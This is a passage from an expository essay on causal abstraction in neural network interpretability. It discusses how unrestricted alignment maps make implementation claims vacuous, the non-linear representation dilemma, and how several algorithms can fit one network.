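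The construction also resembles the false implementation with three regions. Each latent coordinate identifies the whole hidden state, just as each region records abcI, and the number of values it can take grows in the same way. In the XOR network with a variable in every layer, a coordinate takes 4 values in the first layer, 16 in the second and 256 in the third.

Chalmers's system has to grow physically to hold its records, whereas a real-valued activation can hold any amount of information. Activations on an actual computer have finite precision, but they reach their limit only after several layers. With 32-bit activations, a fifth layer would use all 2³² values of a coordinate, and a sixth would need 2⁶⁴. Researchers usually test an algorithm whose variables are all in one layer, where this growth has not yet begun. The argument that false implementations are harmless in practice is therefore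 much weaker for neural networks than for Chalmers's system.

His requirement of separate regions excludes the construction. In a network, each variable would need its own neurons, which amounts to allowing only the identity map. In the XOR network with one hidden layer, v can be assigned to the first neuron, the second or both. The best choice agrees with Algorithm 1 on 8 of the 16 combinations of source and base inputs, and with Algorithm 2 on 11, so neither algorithm passes. This seems right, because the first activation already contains the answer.

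But requiring separate regions also rules out the AND network whose two arguments lie along rotated axes, and the matches that DAS finds only by rotating a layer. Chalmers suspected that this requirement might be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can keep a variable's value in different places at different times. He suggested that a weaker form of independence might be enough. If independence means only that the components can take their values in any combination, the theorem's coordinates are independent, because a swap can combine any source with any base.

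Chalmers also considered requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, rather than a long list of separate cases. That would count against a map that places mixed states according to a table of answers, but he left open what "uniform" means. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) pursues a related idea by looking for a procedure that identifies the automaton a physical system "naturally implements".

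### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow every invertible map, they can expect a match whatever the network does. Between these extremes, a more complex map usually gets a higher IIA, and there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in IIA justifies. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

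A researcher can't use the swap test to find out how the network encodes its variables without first assuming something about the encoding, because the test needs an alignment map, which depends on such an assumption.

Researchers who used probes had the same dispute about complexity and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. One proposal was to plot a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Another, minimum description length, adds the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and a smaller total is better.

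The second proposal doesn't remove the problem for alignment maps, because the researcher decides how many swaps to draw, and that number can determine which map wins. Suppose a simple map scores 95% on 10,000 True/False swaps and a more complex one scores 99%. Correcting the errors takes about 2,860 bits for the simple map and 810 for the complex one, so the complex map wins if its description is less than about 2,050 bits longer. With 100,000 swaps and the same scores, it wins if its description is less than about 20,500 bits longer.

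Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Someone with reason to believe that a network stores the relevant features linearly may restrict the maps to linear ones. Anyone else may have to study the trade-off between complexity and accuracy without a rule for resolving it.

### Making the permitted maps part of the claim

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. The claim "this network implements this algorithm" is then incomplete until someone states the class, and the same network may implement an algorithm relative to one class but not another.

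They illustrate the choice with a circuit for hierarchical equality. It computes v1 ("x1 equals x2") and also computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, then outputs that answer. The circuit has no component for v2 ("x3 equals x4"). But v2 is True exactly when v1 and the answer agree, so a simple invertible map turns the pair (v1, answer) into (v1, v2).

Suppose the input is (A, A, B, C), for which v1 is True and the answer is False. Setting v1 to False changes the latent pair (v1, v2) from (True, False) to (False, False), and mapping back gives an answer of True because v1 and v2 now agree. The circuit then outputs True, and so does the algorithm with both equalities. The circuit and the algorithm match under every such intervention, although the map carries out the final comparison. The circuit therefore implements the algorithm relative to maps of this kind, but not relative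 to rotations, which fail for the same reason that linear maps fail in the third layer of the trained network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count even an unrestricted match as implementation. They adopt an account on which explaining a system means knowing what would happen if something about it were different, and being able, at least in principle, to control it. A perfect map provides both for every question about the algorithm. It also lets someone change one variable without changing the others.

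They argue that a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation. People usually want an explanation that also predicts what a system will do with other inputs or after more training, often on a task that nobody has fully specified. Suppose a child can judge hierarchical equality for shapes and faces, and we explain this by the algorithm that computes both equalities. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed on a version with arrows. An algorithm that matches the system only through a contrived map gives little reason to expect this, so the best class of maps may depend on the system and on how it learns.

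They also write that such maps were strikingly hard to find in the experiments and that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them. The second claim is true only of the algorithm that copies x1. RevNets matched both And-Or-And and And-Or to the same trained networks, and they matched the IOI algorithm to untrained Pythia models. The difficulty of finding such maps is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

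The two positions differ little in practice. Sutter and colleagues call the unrestricted notion vacuous, while Geiger, Harding and Icard call it true but often unhelpful. Both groups would want to know which maps produced a high score. For the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to run And-Or-And, a complete claim would be that it implements And-Or-And but not And-Or relative to rotations of its second layer, and comes close to implementing both relative to ten-block RevNets.

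Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because it treats one particular pair of different objects as equal. The algorithm with both equalities fits this network almost perfectly, and an algorithm with that one exception written into its rule fits perfectly. To say that the network mistook the objects for equal, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that its simplicity may justify this preference, because simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better.

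### What counts as an intervention

An alignment map also determines which change to the network counts as which intervention on the algorithm. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how choosing what counts as an intervention can make a causal model impossible to refute.

The example is a conversation about two measured quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Sofia believes A causes B. If she is right, setting B to 5 should not change A. If B causes A instead, it should raise the average of A to 2.5.

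Omar does something that makes B equal 5 every time, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until B is always 5 and A is distributed as before, and she takes this as confirmation. But she accepts an action as "setting B" only if A's distribution stays the same, so her prediction would have come true even if B caused A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model's own definition of an intervention decides which actions count as interventions, every model that fits the ordinary observations passes every experiment. They then list several desirable properties for a rule connecting actions to interventions, and prove that any rule with all of them is circular in this way. They also describe five rules that aren't circular, each of which therefore lacks at least one of the properties.

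Building an unrestricted map closely follows Sofia's procedure. In the XOR network, the hidden state (−2, 0) counts as "v from input 10, the rest from input 01" under Algorithm 1 because the network outputs 0 there. If the network had output 1, whoever built the map would have chosen another state. DAS is less circular because it must use a single map for all swaps, and its final score comes from swaps outside the training data. How much this protects against circularity depends on which maps are allowed. A rotation can fail in many ways, and it did fail on the distributive-law networks, while the RevNets almost never failed.

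### Linear maps, complexity limits and linguistic theory

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Later layers work largely by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction, and a rotation can do little of the algorithm's computation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models behave on new versions of a task. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. The main objection is that networks don't have to store variables linearly, and some small ones don't. In recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, the direction of a vector records the symbol and its size records the position. If the vector for A has length 1 in first position and 0.1 in second, the sequence A, A is stored as a vector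 of length 1.1 in the same direction, and no linear subspace contains the first position without the second. Some other well-known cases, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week, are less of a problem. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can assign both of the plane's coordinates to one variable.

A limit on complexity would allow non-linear maps but favour simple ones. A researcher could report the smallest map that reaches, say, 99% IIA instead of the best IIA that any map achieves. This would separate the trained Pythia-410M, for which a one-block RevNet is enough, from the untrained model, which needs a larger one. The main objection is that the result depends on how one measures simplicity. On the distributive-law task, rotations favoured And-Or and small RevNets favoured And-Or-And, although both kinds of map are simple in some sense. A simple map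 can also compute a step of the algorithm that the network does not. For the circuit that never computes v2, a map with a single comparison is enough, and any reasonable limit would allow it.

Theory about the task can also supply restrictions. The 2025 position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the search for alignment maps is essentially unconstrained and that linguistics can provide explicit constraints that a test could refute. Its case studies come from phonology, the study of sound systems, and morphology, the study of word forms.

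An English pronunciation rule shows how this might work. The plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and "z" in "dogs", depending on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the sound before it. The past tense ending follows the same rule, sounding like "t" in "walked" and "d" in "jogged". If a single variable records whether the vocal cords vibrate during the preceding sound, a map trained on swaps in plurals should also produce the right changes in past tenses. A map that works only for plurals would be evidence against the claim.

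Constraints of this kind are more specific than a limit on the number of parameters, and researchers can state them before running the search. But they depend on a theory of human language, and a network may produce the right endings by another method. They also restrict what the variable does more than how the map finds it, so a flexible map trained on both endings could itself learn the rule and satisfy the constraint.

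### Several algorithms in one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, shows that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. This can happen even with the strictest maps, so it is a separate problem from the theorem, which relies on unrestricted maps.

A slightly different XOR network shows how it arises. Its first hidden layer copies the inputs a and b into two neurons. Its second layer has one neuron for a OR b and another for a AND b. The network outputs 1 if the OR neuron is on and the AND neuron is off.

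Algorithm 1 stores a as v and outputs v XOR b. It fits the first layer perfectly with the identity map. When we replace the value of the neuron that holds a with its value from the source input, the later layers receive the source's a and the base's b, and they compute the XOR. Algorithm 2 stores a AND b, and it fits the second layer perfectly, also with the identity map. The two algorithms give different outputs when their own variables are swapped, but each correctly describes the network at its own layer. If we test each algorithm at the other's layer, neither fits under the identity map. The test therefore still rejects wrong claims here, provided that they name a layer.

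Chalmers thought it normal for one system to implement several computations. A computer can run several programs at once, and a brain may implement different automata at different levels of detail. In his view, a description is empty only if every system satisfies it. The philosopher Shagrir has argued that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at the same time. He considers this a problem for the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind, since such a system might then have several minds.

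For a neural network, non-uniqueness and the theorem differ in how many algorithms reach an IIA of 100%. In the first layer of this network, only three of the 4,096 table algorithms for XOR reach it with the identity map, because that map can assign v only the neuron for a, the neuron for b, or both. With unrestricted maps, all 4,096 reach it in the same layer.
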